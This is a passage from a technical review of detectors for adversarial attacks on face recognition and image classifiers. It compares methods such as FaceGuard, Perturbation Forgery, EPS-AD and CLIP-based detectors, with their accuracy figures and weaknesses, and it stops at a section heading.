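The detector is a small network with four convolutional layers. At every training step, it learns to separate real faces from the generator's current output. Deb and colleagues trained the system on CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 photographs, after removing 84 people who also appear in LFW. They tested it on attacks against ArcFace, a different matcher from the one that guided the generator.

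FaceGuard correctly classified 99.81% of images on LFW, 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ, averaged over six attacks. It used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is a harder test than AUROC because the threshold was not adjusted to suit the attacks. FaceGuard also stayed accurate on three sets of photographs it had not trained on, whereas SPAD trained on LFW failed on CelebA-HQ.

On LFW, the detector wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real faces, or 0.31%, and missed 46 of 54,984 attacked ones. At that rate, a service with 100,000 honest users a day would wrongly flag about 306 of them. The wrongly flagged faces tended to be in extreme poses. Of the missed attacks, 44 came from GFLM, which warps the face, and two from AdvFaces. These counts match the published accuracies for the individual attacks, which is reassuring because other results in this field often fail such checks. Even this paper gives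 an average of 87.03% for a rival detector by Agarwal and colleagues, when its six scores average 82.34%.

The GFLM result is surprising because the generator only adds perturbations and never warps a face, yet the detector caught more than 99.5% of the faces GFLM warped. The warping was quite severe, which may have helped. GFLM images had an average structural similarity of 0.55 to the originals (identical images score 1), compared with 0.83 or more for FGSM, PGD and AdvFaces. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary detector trained on three gradient-based attacks scored 50.00% on GFLM, the same as guessing.

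Deb and colleagues also changed parts of the training. The table shows accuracy on LFW in percent.

| Training | AdvFaces | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Six real attacks, no generator | 91.72 | 97.12 |
| Generator without diversity loss | 95.42 | 98.23 |
| Full FaceGuard | 99.84 | 99.81 |
| Detector also acts as discriminator | 50.00 | – |
| Generator trained first, then detector | 52.01 | – |

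The top row is the most relevant to the choice of training data because its detector had trained on all six attacks in the test and still did worse than the one trained on generated perturbations. Variety may be the reason, since a stored set of attack images stays the same while the generator's output changes throughout training. The last row supports this explanation. A detector trained only on perturbations from a finished generator was barely better than guessing on AdvFaces, even though such a generator can still produce many perturbations for each face. The detector apparently also has to be trained on the weaker and cruder perturbations from earlier in training.

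In the fourth row, the generator is trained to fool the detector, and the detector ends up unable to tell the classes apart. The full system avoids this by training the generator to fool only FaceNet and the discriminator, so the detector can keep improving.

FaceGuard doesn't need stored attack images, but it still generates attacks during training. The matcher it attacks can be different from the one it protects. Its generator finds perturbations that fool the matcher, so its designers didn't have to draw the traces of attacks by hand, as SPAD's did. FaceGuard's results are good evidence that varied substitutes can prepare a detector for attacks it has not seen. They are weaker evidence for SPAD's approach, because FaceGuard's substitutes are themselves attacks.

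### Noise modelled on FGSM

Perturbation Forgery, described in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, generates new noise by varying the noise from a real attack. It runs FGSM on 1,000 images, subtracts the originals to isolate the noise, and computes the noise's mean and covariance. For every batch of training images, it shifts both by random amounts and draws new noise from the resulting Gaussian distribution.

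The program then restricts the noise to small areas, because generative attacks tend to alter the important parts of a picture. One network marks the object that stands out from the background, and Grad-CAM marks the areas that most influence a classifier's output. The program keeps the noise only at pixels that at least one of these marks and where the Sobel operator also detects a sharp change in brightness. It adds the masked noise to half the images and trains an XceptionNet to distinguish them from the untouched half.

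The inventors justify the random shifts with their covering theorem, but the theorem does not guarantee detection, so the method has to be judged by its test results. The table compares the method's AUROC with SPAD's, in percent.

| Attack | Images | SPAD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPIM | Faces | 92.56 | 98.85 |
| Adv-Makeup | Faces | 96.57 | 97.62 |
| AMT-GAN | Faces | 89.69 | 92.16 |
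| CDA | Objects | 93.85 | 98.78 |
| TTP | Objects | 90.64 | 96.78 |
| M3D | Objects | 89.84 | 93.64 |
| Diff-Attack | Objects | 88.62 | 92.23 |
| Diff-PGD | Objects | 88.79 | 92.23 |

Perturbation Forgery did better than SPAD on every attack, but by only about one point on Adv-Makeup. If that test used the roughly 300 photographs of each kind in the Makeup dataset, the difference could easily be due to chance. The lead on the two diffusion-based attacks is more than three points. But if the scores follow a bell curve, as assumed for SPAD's scores on faces, an operator who accepted a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 38% of Diff-Attack images with Perturbation Forgery, compared with 27% with SPAD.

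The inventors report that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught between 97.6% and 98.7% of the images from each of nine gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs. They do not give the same figures for faces or for diffusion-based attacks, where such figures would be more useful.

The mask accounts for most of the success against generative attacks. The team removed its parts one at a time and measured the AUROC, in percent, on photographs of objects.

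| Version | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.78 | 96.78 | 93.64 | 92.23 | 92.23 |
| Without the object mask | 97.55 | 95.85 | 93.20 | 91.97 | 91.35 |
| Without Grad-CAM | 98.64 | 95.10 | 92.62 | 90.31 | 90.62 |
| Without the Sobel step | 98.68 | 72.35 | 69.84 | 52.31 | 55.47 |

Without the Sobel step, the detector did little better than guessing on the diffusion-based attacks, except for CDA, whose noise covers more of the picture. This is further evidence that a substitute works when it resembles the traces of the attack. Neither this result nor SPAD's experiments settle whether the position of the noise matters. Removing the Sobel step moves noise into smooth areas but also makes it much denser, and the inventors attribute the poor detection to its density. Testing noise as sparse as the Sobel step produces, but at random positions,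 would separate the two effects.

The settings are another reason for caution. The inventors write that they had to find the sizes of the random shifts through repeated experiments, and that the mask thresholds strongly affect the scores on M3D and Diff-PGD. If they used the test attacks for this tuning, those attacks were not entirely unseen.

Perturbation Forgery satisfies fewer meanings of "without attack data" than SPAD or LiBRe. It starts from one known attack, running FGSM against some network and computing statistics from the output. It then runs no more attacks, and the detector works without access to the protected matcher. FGSM is not essential, since starting from five other gradient-based attacks gave between 99.35% and 99.87% on CIFAR-10. All six attacks are gradient-based, so the result doesn't show that other kinds of attack would work as a starting point.

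### Whether 1,000 samples are enough

A covariance matrix covering every pixel value in a 256 by 256 photograph would not fit in a graphics card's memory. According to the supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, the program therefore models noise in patches of 32 by 32 pixels and joins them to cover a larger image. With three colour channels, each patch has 3,072 values, and a 256 by 256 photograph needs 64 patches.

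A covariance matrix for 3,072 values has 3,072 × 3,073 / 2, or about 4.7 million, distinct entries, while a thousand noise samples contain only about 3.1 million numbers. More importantly, 1,000 samples can vary around their average in at most 999 independent directions. In the other 2,073 or more, the estimated variance is zero, even if real FGSM noise varies there. So 1,000 samples cannot determine the full covariance without an assumption about its structure, such as that the correlation between two pixels depends only on their distance.

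A draw from a Gaussian with this covariance is always a random blend of the 1,000 FGSM samples. The "new" noise used to train the detector is therefore a mixture of real attack output until the program adds its random shifts.

The random shifts add noise in other directions, but the published formula for the covariance is flawed because it adds a matrix of independent random numbers. A covariance matrix must be symmetric, since the covariance of two pixels does not depend on their order, and a random matrix almost never is. It also cannot have a negative variance in any direction, but the random numbers are likely to produce one among the many directions where the estimated variance is zero. The published steps do not correct the matrix, so the software must either do so or draw noise from a distribution other than the one stated.

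A further step selects draws by their probability density. The selection formula keeps draws whose density is below a threshold, but the text describes the threshold as a way to exclude unlikely draws, which have low density. The usual density formula also requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which does not exist when some variances are zero.

The detector may not need an accurate covariance. The team varied the number of FGSM samples and tested the detector against PGD on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 82.78% with 100 samples, 93.68% with 250, 98.66% with 500 and 99.65% with 1,000. With 2,000 it was 99.48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Performance therefore levels off well before the 3,073 samples needed to estimate a nonzero variance in every direction.

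A simple explanation is that the network learns the noise's texture, meaning the variance of a typical pixel value and its correlation with its neighbours. These are averages over thousands of positions, so a few hundred samples give good estimates of them. With only 100 samples, the network may instead learn to recognise the particular patterns in the blend. The sizes of the random shifts also had little effect on PGD detection, as one would expect if the general texture of FGSM noise matters more than the theorem's covering.

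### Why papers disagree about the same detector

LiBRe scored at least 99.8% on every face attack in its own paper, but *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* reports 53.45% for it on TIPIM, barely better than guessing. The two tests differ in several ways, including attack strength, which was 16/255 in the original test and 4/255 in the later one. If the later test kept LiBRe's original settings for faces, the training noise had a limit at least four times that of the attack, and LiBRe was not trained to assign high uncertainty to such small perturbations. In the same comparison, LiBRe did well on two of three physical attacks, which make much larger changes.

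The weaker perturbations probably don't fully explain LiBRe's drop on faces. On photographs of objects, LiBRe scored 92.59% on BIM and 87.25% on MIM at 4/255, compared with 98.4% and 99.6% at 16/255 in its own paper, and those drops are far smaller than the one on faces. TIPIM may be especially hard for LiBRe because it pushes a photograph towards another person's identity, and the copies of the matcher might all match it to the same wrong person. Deng and colleagues' face experiments tested only evasion attacks.

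LiBRe's score of 53.45% could also be due to the set-up. The supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* describes training LiBRe on ImageNet100's photographs of objects, but does not describe a version for faces. LiBRe is supposed to be part of the face matcher, so a network trained on objects would not be a fair test. The score therefore shows that LiBRe's original results do not extend to every set-up, but it is poor evidence of how a properly trained LiBRe would handle faint attacks.

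The published version of the later paper specifies LFW for the TIPIM test, so a change of dataset cannot explain SPAD's fall from 100% to 92.56%. The weaker noise or the smaller images could have caused the drop, and a detector that depends on fine texture could be sensitive to either.

The performance of LID, an older detector that needs attack images, depends heavily on which attack it is trained on. Deng and colleagues trained a separate LID detector for each attack, and it scored 99.9% on BIM. Wang and colleagues trained it only on FGSM, and it scored 74.0% on BIM with LFW faces. The first figure measures detection of a known attack and the second measures generalisation to a new one, so the gap doesn't mean that either team made a mistake. The images and attack strengths also differed.

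Some of the apparent agreement between papers is not independent either. The Perturbation Forgery team seems to have reused the 2023 scores on physical attacks as well as makeup attacks in its comparison. The physical-attack scores for SPAD and LID match after rounding, although the 2023 paper lists VGGFace2 as the source of the photographs and the later paper lists LFW. Only one of SPAD's six scores on faces, the one on TIPIM, appears to come from a new test.

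Reusing results is common and saves computing time, but it weakens the comparison. Perturbation Forgery's lead of 2.5 points on AMT-GAN may partly reflect a different sample of faces or a different run of the attack. The published paper also repeats the early version's SPAD scores on generative attacks against objects, even though SPAD's scores on gradient-based attacks went up. If that increase came from training SPAD better, the comparison on diffusion-based attacks still uses the less well-trained SPAD.

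In each of these comparisons, the team running the test had developed one of the detectors. A team usually knows how to get the best results from its own method and may spend less effort on the others. A fairer comparison would train each detector as its inventors recommend and test them all on the same faces, attacked at several strengths.

### Random vectors instead of altered images

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) used random numbers instead of images as substitute examples, and trained a detector on these and clean photographs. The detector finds adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a network overlook or misidentify an object. The tests involved people, animals and everyday objects, not faces, but they are still relevant because the researchers trained the same detector on real attacks and on substitutes. SPAD's inventors made that comparison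 with only one attack.

SpaNN analyses the first layer of the network it protects, where a patch tends to produce a dense area of strong activity. It keeps only the points whose activity exceeds a given fraction of the maximum, groups neighbouring points into clusters and records four measurements, such as the number of clusters. It repeats this for 20 fractions, which gives 80 numbers per photograph. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the photograph as clean or attacked.

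The standard version takes its "attacked" examples from photographs with a real patch. The variant instead pairs each clean photograph with 80 random numbers from a normal distribution and labels those numbers adversarial. Because the numbers need not resemble measurements from any photograph, the network can learn only what clean measurements look like, which makes the task close to ordinary anomaly detection.

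With 20 fractions, the variant was less accurate than the standard version in all ten tests. The gap was 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and INRIA, a set of photographs of people. On Pascal VOC, which contains more varied scenes, the variant's accuracy for a single patch was 84.17%, compared with 95.67% for the standard version. The standard version had an advantage in these tests because it had trained on the same kind of patch.

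A fairer comparison uses a patch that was new to both versions, a natural-looking picture made with a diffusion model. Combining the published figures for patches that did and did not fool the network, the standard version's accuracy was 91.7% on INRIA and 85.2% on Pascal VOC, while the variant's was 87.5% and 71.7%. Training on one real patch therefore prepared the detector for a different one better than training on random numbers did. In FaceGuard, by contrast, training on generated perturbations worked better than training on real attacks, perhaps because those perturbations were much closer than random numbers to what an attack produces.

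The variant stores no attack images and runs no attack, but it needs access to the first layer of the protected network. It also benefits from knowledge of attacks, since Byrd Victorica and colleagues chose the four measurements after comparing clean and patched photographs. The random numbers work as well as they do partly because these measurements already separate clean photographs from patched ones.

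The number of fractions also affects the variant's accuracy. For the new patch on Pascal VOC, accuracy was 51.5% with four fractions, 76.4% with ten, 71.7% with 20 and 62.4% with 50. A developer with only clean photographs could not have measured these differences to find that ten was the best choice.

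## Detectors trained without substitute attacks

Some detectors, such as ODIN, ReAct and the Mahalanobis distance, need only clean images and an existing network, not even random vectors like SpaNN's. More recent detectors use much larger pretrained networks, either diffusion models, which generate images, or CLIP, which links images with text.

If these detectors recognise unseen attacks as well as SPAD does, nobody needs to design artificial noise. But the main ones all use real attack images in their training or design, and researchers have tested only two on faces.

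### Scoring an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, which requires estimating an image's score, ∇ₓ log p(x). The score gives the change to each pixel that would make the image more typical of the training photographs. It is usually small for a typical image and large for an unusual one.

Suppose the difference d between neighbouring pixels on smooth skin follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then −d, so a clean pair that differs by one step has a score of −1. If an attack moves each pixel five steps away from the other, the difference becomes 11 and the score becomes −11. The score responds to the same fine texture that noise-trained detectors learn, but nobody has to specify what the noise looks like.

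Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, built the detector EPS-AD on this idea. They found that a single score is unreliable, because clean and attacked images overlap heavily and the result depends on the noise level at which the model computes it. They therefore add noise to the image at many levels and average the scores:

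S(x) = E_{t∼U(0,T)} [∇ₓ log p_t(x)]

Here p_t is the distribution of clean photographs after the program adds noise at level t. The model has 1,000 noise levels. EPS-AD uses the lowest 50 for ImageNet photographs and the lowest 20 for CIFAR-10's small images. More noise hides the attack. In the skin example, noise that raises the variance of the difference from 1 to 10 shrinks the average scores to −0.1 and −1.1.

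The average S(x) has as many components as the image has pixel values. EPS-AD compares it with the averages for n clean images using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y))

The xᵢ are the clean images, y is the image under test, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the clean images have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another and to y, the result is 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2. If y's average similarity to them is only 0.3, the result rises to 1.2.

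Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that assumes clean pixel values are independent and follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, a perturbation η shifts the average score by an amount proportional to η. But assuming independence leaves out the texture that makes attacks easy to see. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 steps, a change of five steps shifts a pixel's score by only a tenth of its normal spread, whereas the attack on the skin pair shifted the score by ten times its normal spread. EPS-AD probably works better than the theorem suggests because a real diffusion model has learned that neighbouring pixels are alike.

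### The attack images behind EPS-AD

Part of the similarity k in EPS-AD is a neural network that Zhang and colleagues trained on attacks. According to their supplement, they used 10,000 clean images, 10,000 FGSM images and 10,000 images from a version of FGSM that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The diffusion model was trained without attacks, but EPS-AD as a whole does not qualify as "without attack data" even in the weakest sense.

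A simpler version, EPS-N, uses only the length of S(x), so it doesn't need a trained similarity measure. On ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, it had an AUROC of 99.9% for FGSM and 99.8% for PGD, but 92.2% for BIM and 91.1% for TIM. EPS-AD scored 100% on all four. The gap was much wider at 1/255, where across twelve attacks EPS-N scored between 54.6% and 69.4% and EPS-AD between 95.5% and 99.97%.

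This gain may come partly from using the direction of S(x) as well as its length and partly from training on FGSM, but the experiments do not separate the two. Training the similarity on attacks is not enough by itself, since it reached only about 71% when Zhang and colleagues gave it the raw images instead of the images' average scores.

EPS-AD is insensitive to the number of noise levels, as has been claimed, but only above a minimum. On the FGSM variant, its AUROC was 56.6% with five levels, 69.1% with ten, 99.2% with 20 and 100% with 50. A developer without attack images would have struggled to discover that ten levels were too few.

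### EPS-AD compared with SPAD

Zhang and colleagues tested EPS-AD only on photographs of objects and did not compare it with SPAD, which appeared in the same year. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* later tested both detectors, including on faces. The table gives its AUROC results in percent.

| Attack | Images | SPAD | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gradient-based and adaptive attacks, mean | ImageNet100 | 98.43 | 99.63 |
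| CDA | ImageNet100 | 93.85 | 96.74 |
| TTP | ImageNet100 | 90.64 | 69.97 |
| M3D | ImageNet100 | 89.84 | 72.65 |
| Diff-Attack | ImageNet100 | 88.62 | 47.00 |
| Diff-PGD | ImageNet100 | 88.79 | 15.07 |
| TIPIM | Faces | 92.56 | 96.47 |
| Printed stickers | Faces | 99.75 | 94.62 |
| Printed glasses | Faces | 92.44 | 92.60 |
| Printed masks | Faces | 98.63 | 95.78 |

EPS-AD scored higher than SPAD on each of the eight attacks in the first row, all at a strength of 4/255. The difference was 1.2 points, and SPAD put about four times as many pairs of a clean and an attacked image in the wrong order. On TIPIM, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, EPS-AD would catch about 59% of attacked faces at a false-positive rate of 1%, and SPAD would catch about 39%. The results on printed objects are weaker evidence, because SPAD's scores there seem to be reused from the 2023 paper.

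The order reverses for most generative attacks. An AUROC of 15.07% on Diff-PGD means EPS-AD gave the clean image a higher adversarial score than the attacked one in about 85% of pairs. The paper attributes the poor results to the uneven noise that generative attacks leave. Uneven noise could explain an AUROC near 50%, as on Diff-Attack, but an AUROC far below 50% requires clean images to score consistently higher than attacked ones.

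A likelier reason is that Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to make its images look natural. This may remove some of the irregular detail of a real photograph, in which case another diffusion model would score the result as more typical than the photograph. Reversing EPS-AD's decisions would catch many of these images but miss ordinary gradient-based attacks.

Diffusion models can still help detect such attacks. DIRE, a detector of AI-generated images, measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs a picture, and it scored 91.43% on Diff-PGD in the same comparison. EPS-AD's failure therefore seems to come from how it uses its diffusion model.

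EPS-AD is also slow. It took 396.81 seconds to process 100 ImageNet photographs, or about 4 seconds each, compared with 4.56 seconds in total for SPAD, because the diffusion model has to run once for every noise level. At those speeds, 100,000 identity checks would take 4.6 days with EPS-AD and 76 minutes with SPAD. In the original EPS-AD paper, the detector took 2.37 seconds per photograph on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Halving the width and height of the photographs reduced this to 0.78 seconds, with almost no loss of accuracy on the one attack tested.

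### Comparing images with descriptions of damage

CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. An image's vector mainly reflects what the picture shows, but faint noise also shifts it.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes A4D, a detector that uses this shift, as zero-shot. A4D records the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of each of ten phrases, including "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with unnatural texture".

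To learn which similarities are normal, A4D needs 200 clean images from the kind of data it will protect. It subtracts the clean average for each phrase and divides by the standard deviation. It then finds the first principal component v₁, the weighted combination of the ten numbers that varies most among the clean images. The detection score of a new image is

s = ũᵀv₁

where ũ holds its ten standardised similarities. With only two phrases, suppose an image is 3 standard deviations above the clean average on one and 1.5 on the other, and both weights are 0.71. Its score is then about 3.2, while a typical clean image scores near 0.

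It is not obvious that this combination should detect attacks. Large deviations are least surprising in the directions where clean images vary most, so the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone has to decide whether high or low scores indicate an attack. Krakover and colleagues do not explain how they choose the sign from clean images alone.

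They did use attacked images to design the detector. They picked the phrases by how well each performed on a validation set, where "A noisy image" was nearly useless. They also compared four ways of combining the similarities in a test on several attacks, and chose the principal component. The scores in that test for DeiT-Small, one of the four classifiers they attacked, are identical to the main results for it, so those main results probably come from the images that guided the design. "Zero-shot" is accurate in that nobody trains CLIP for the task, but the designers knew the attacks.

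For attacks with a fixed perturbation limit, set here to 8/255, the AUROC across the four classifiers was 93.8% to 99.6% on FGSM, 95.4% to 99.7% on PGD and 83.2% to 99.4% on BIM. It fell to between 62.8% and 86.3% on CW and DeepFool, which search for a very small perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Krakover and colleagues suggest that CLIP misses these attacks because their changes follow the edges of objects instead of resembling random noise. The changes may also be fainter, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

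The images were small photographs of everyday objects and pictures of road surfaces. Krakover and colleagues did not test A4D on faces or compare it with SPAD or EPS-AD. If edge-following changes are hard for CLIP, attacks that alter the detailed areas around the eyes and mouth could be too. A4D is fast, taking 0.0091 seconds per image on an RTX 3090.

### Learning from one attack with a pretrained encoder

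A different group, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, also used CLIP but trained it on attacked faces. They leave its original weights unchanged and add a small network, called an adapter, that adjusts the image vector f:

f* = α · A(f) + (1 − α) · f

A is the adapter and α sets how much it contributes. Each caption consists of several vectors, learned during training and used in place of ordinary words, followed by the word "Clean" or "Adversarial". The detector has 0.59 million trainable parameters, compared with 11.18 million in ResNet-18, a conventional image classifier.

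The benchmark consists of CelebA-HQ faces and the same eight gradient-based attacks as SPAD's main tests, at perturbation sizes of 5/255 and 10/255. The training data contain 1,999 clean faces and 1,000 attacked faces per attack method. For the tests on unseen attacks, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate detector on each attack and tested it on all eight. The detector trained on FGSM at 5/255 reached 99.80% accuracy on PGD, 98.39% on TIM and 94.47% on TIPIM. Training on TIM instead raised accuracy on TIPIM to 99.09%.

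Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. The paper also reports the macro-F1 score, which gives the clean and attacked classes equal weight. On TIPIM, the FGSM-trained detector's macro-F1 was only 84.39%. Together, the two measures imply that about 7% of the test images were clean, so a detector that flagged every image would have been about 93% accurate.

The result on TIPIM is nevertheless good. If each test used the same clean faces and threshold, the FGSM-trained detector caught about 94% of TIPIM faces and about 98% of TIM faces, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean faces. Wang and colleagues' plain XceptionNet, also trained on FGSM, caught 49.2% of TIM faces from CelebA-HQ at the same nominal strength.

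Pretraining may explain this difference, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how well ResNet-18 generalises from one attack to another. The paper also gives CelebA as the source of the clean faces, while the attacked faces come from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of that collection. If that wording is accurate, the detector could have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. It cannot have relied on that alone, since its accuracy on TIPIM depended on which attack it had trained on.

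The paper compares its detector only with ResNet-18 and with versions of the detector that lack either the adapter or the learned caption vectors. It does not compare the detector with SPAD or cite SPAD. The benchmark also contains no makeup attacks or other generative attacks, which are the harder test for a detector trained on gradient-based noise.

### Testing a batch of images together

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also relies on clean images, but it judges many incoming images at once by comparing the batch with a set of clean reference images. It measures how widely the protected classifier's features are spread across the batch and how much each image's features change when random noise is added. It then repeatedly shuffles the batch and the reference images into new groups, and flags the batch if the original difference between the batch and the reference set is larger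 than 95% of the differences between shuffled groups.

This procedure limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches without training on attacks, if the reference images represent normal traffic. On CIFAR-10, it flagged every batch of ten PGD images at 4/255. When only ten of the 50 images in a batch were attacked, it flagged 35% of batches.

Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a complement to detectors that judge single images. It would suit a face recognition service that faces many attacks better than one that faces an occasional impostor. If a service checked 100,000 users a day in batches of 50, the permitted false-alarm rate would allow 100 false alarms a day, each involving 50 people. USAD requires the classifier's internal features, and Zhou and colleagues did not test it on faces.

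### Data needs, speed and missed attacks

The detectors that judge single images have different requirements and main weaknesses. Their scores come from different images, attack strengths and metrics, so the table is not a ranking.

| | EPS-AD | A4D | 2025 CLIP detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | Diffusion model | CLIP | CLIP |
| Additional clean images | 10,000 for training, plus a reference set | 200 | 1,999 |
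| Use of attack images | 20,000 for training | Choosing phrases and scoring method | 1,000 of one attack for training |
| Tested on faces | Only in the later comparison | No | Yes |
| Seconds per image | 2.4 to 4.0 on ImageNet | 0.009 | Not reported |
| Weakest results | Diff-PGD, Diff-Attack | CW, DeepFool | TIPIM after training on FGSM |

Training on artificial perturbations seems convenient but not essential for detecting gradient-based noise. EPS-N, which used a model of clean images and no attack training, detected FGSM and PGD almost perfectly at 4/255 but did little better than guessing at 1/255. SPAD's main advantage over EPS-AD is speed.

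None of these detectors has a published score on the makeup attacks Adv-Makeup or AMT-GAN. SPAD beats the Mahalanobis detector by 18 points on those two, which suggests that artificial perturbations may still help detect makeup attacks. A pretrained network might do as well without the perturbations, but no one has published that test.

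## Changes of dataset, attack strength and image quality

Most of the tests described so far vary only the attack. The clean and attacked photographs usually come from the same collection as the training images, and the attack noise is about as strong as the training noise. In practice, users send photographs from many cameras and apps, and attackers choose how strong to make the noise.

### Photographs from another dataset

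Wang and colleagues write in their conclusion that SPAD, when trained on LFW, fails to detect attacked faces from CelebA-HQ, although its average on LFW is almost 100%. They give no score for this failure and do not report the reverse test, training on CelebA-HQ and testing on LFW.

The supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* gives scores, but for photographs of objects rather than faces. The team trained three detectors and tested each on ImageNet100 against nine gradient-based attacks at 4/255. All three used noise statistics from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

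| Training images | AUROC on ImageNet100 (%) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39.8–42.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 | 99.0–99.5 |
| ImageNet100 | 98.7–99.4 |

The first detector averages 41%, further below 50% than chance would explain, so it tended to give clean photographs the higher adversarial scores.

In the third row, noise statistics from CIFAR-10 work well on ImageNet100 if the network trains on ImageNet100 photographs. The problem is therefore that the network's learned distinction between clean and noisy images does not carry over from one dataset to the other.

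Image size is a likely reason. The team enlarged every CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 256 pixels a side. If the program added the noise before this step, each noisy pixel became a smooth blotch about eight pixels wide, and neighbouring values that had differed by ten steps would then differ by only one or two. In an ImageNet100 photograph, the same noise can change by the full ten steps from one pixel to the next. A network that had learned to detect faint blotches would miss this fine grain, and might detect more blotches in the ordinary detail of a clean photograph. The team did not test this explanation, but it fits the other evidence that such detectors learn texture. It could also apply to SPAD, since preprocessing enlarges LFW faces and shrinks CelebA-HQ faces.

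The team presents joint training as a way to address the problem. However, the jointly trained detector was trained partly on ImageNet100 photographs, and it did no better than the detector trained on ImageNet100 alone. The result shows that one network can handle both kinds of image. An operator would need to know whether joint training helps with a third kind, and the team did not test this.

A detector can also fail on a mixture of sources even if it works perfectly on each. Suppose a sharp phone photo scores 0.4 when clean and 0.9 when attacked, while a blurry webcam photo scores 0.05 when clean and 0.3 when attacked. Within each source, the attacked image scores higher, so the AUROC is 100%. But no single threshold works for both, because it must be above 0.4 to pass the clean phone photo and below 0.3 to catch the attacked webcam photo. Over the mixture, the AUROC is 75%.

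Two other detectors of adversarial faces did well on new datasets. FaceGuard, trained on CASIA-WebFace, stayed accurate on three other collections. Its generator doesn't fully explain this, because a conventional detector that Deb and colleagues trained on CASIA-WebFace with the six test attacks also did well, scoring 97.5% on LFW, 94.4% on CelebA and 96.9% on FFHQ. Deng and colleagues also trained LiBRe on CASIA-WebFace and tested it on six other collections, including one chosen for large differences in pose and another for large differences in age. They report only averages, but these are so close to 100% that LiBRe must have scored about 98% or more on every collection.

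CASIA-WebFace is far larger than LFW, so SPAD may have needed a larger and more varied training set. Image preparation may also matter, since Deb and colleagues aligned all faces by the same five landmarks and resized them to 160 pixels. LiBRe also had an easier task, with attacks at 16/255. Training SPAD on CASIA-WebFace and testing it on LFW and CelebA-HQ would separate some of these explanations without a new method.

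### How often the test attacks fool the matcher

SPAD's main tests use attacks at a strength of 5/255, which are faint and therefore hard to detect, but may also be nearly harmless. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues measured how often attacked LFW faces fooled ArcFace at different strengths. The table gives the success rate in percent, with ArcFace's threshold set for a false accept rate of 1%.

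| Strength | FGSM | BIM | PGD | RFGSM | MIM | DIM | TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 10/255 | 0.05 | 29.52 | 25.61 | 23.21 | 42.28 | 82.83 | 25.73 |
| 15/255 | 0.25 | 44.00 | 35.26 | 59.07 | 70.22 | 96.85 | 65.11 |
| 20/255 | 2.15 | 76.86 | 69.08 | 74.20 | 83.24 | 99.47 | 83.31 |

At 5/255, every attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. With the stricter threshold for a false accept rate of 0.1%, DIM reached 1.72% and the others stayed below 1%. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack. In Deb and colleagues' test on LFW, ArcFace rejected 0.18% of genuine pairs with no attack, about as often as most of these attacks succeeded.

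Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector need not train on even fainter noise, because such attacks rarely work. But whether they work depends on how well the attacker has tuned them. The appendix used ten steps of 5/255, so with a limit of 5/255, each step was as large as the limit and BIM could change each pixel value only by −5, 0 or +5. The main tests used ten steps of 1/255, which Wang and colleagues say may make the attacks slightly more effective. They do not report success rates for these settings, so readers cannot tell how many of the images in SPAD's main tests would have fooled ArcFace.

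Other experiments suggest that better settings can make attacks much more successful. In *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran BIM with a limit of 10 and ten steps of 1. They attempted impersonation and computed the noise on a different matcher from the one under attack. Both conditions normally make success harder, yet BIM fooled the matcher MobileFace in 80.5% of attempts on LFW. It fooled FaceNet in only 13.9%, so the choice of matcher also has a large effect.

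In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked ArcFace itself on CelebA-HQ. MIM succeeded in almost every case with a limit of 8 and 100 small steps, compared with 42% at 10/255 in the SPAD appendix. However, they also report an image distortion measure that would correspond to typical changes of about 60 on the 0–255 scale, which is impossible with a limit of 8. Either the distortion figure or the stated limit must be wrong or on another scale.

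The success rates in the SPAD appendix are therefore best read as a lower estimate. A patient attacker might achieve substantial success rates at 5/255, or even 3/255.

### Training on weak noise to catch strong noise

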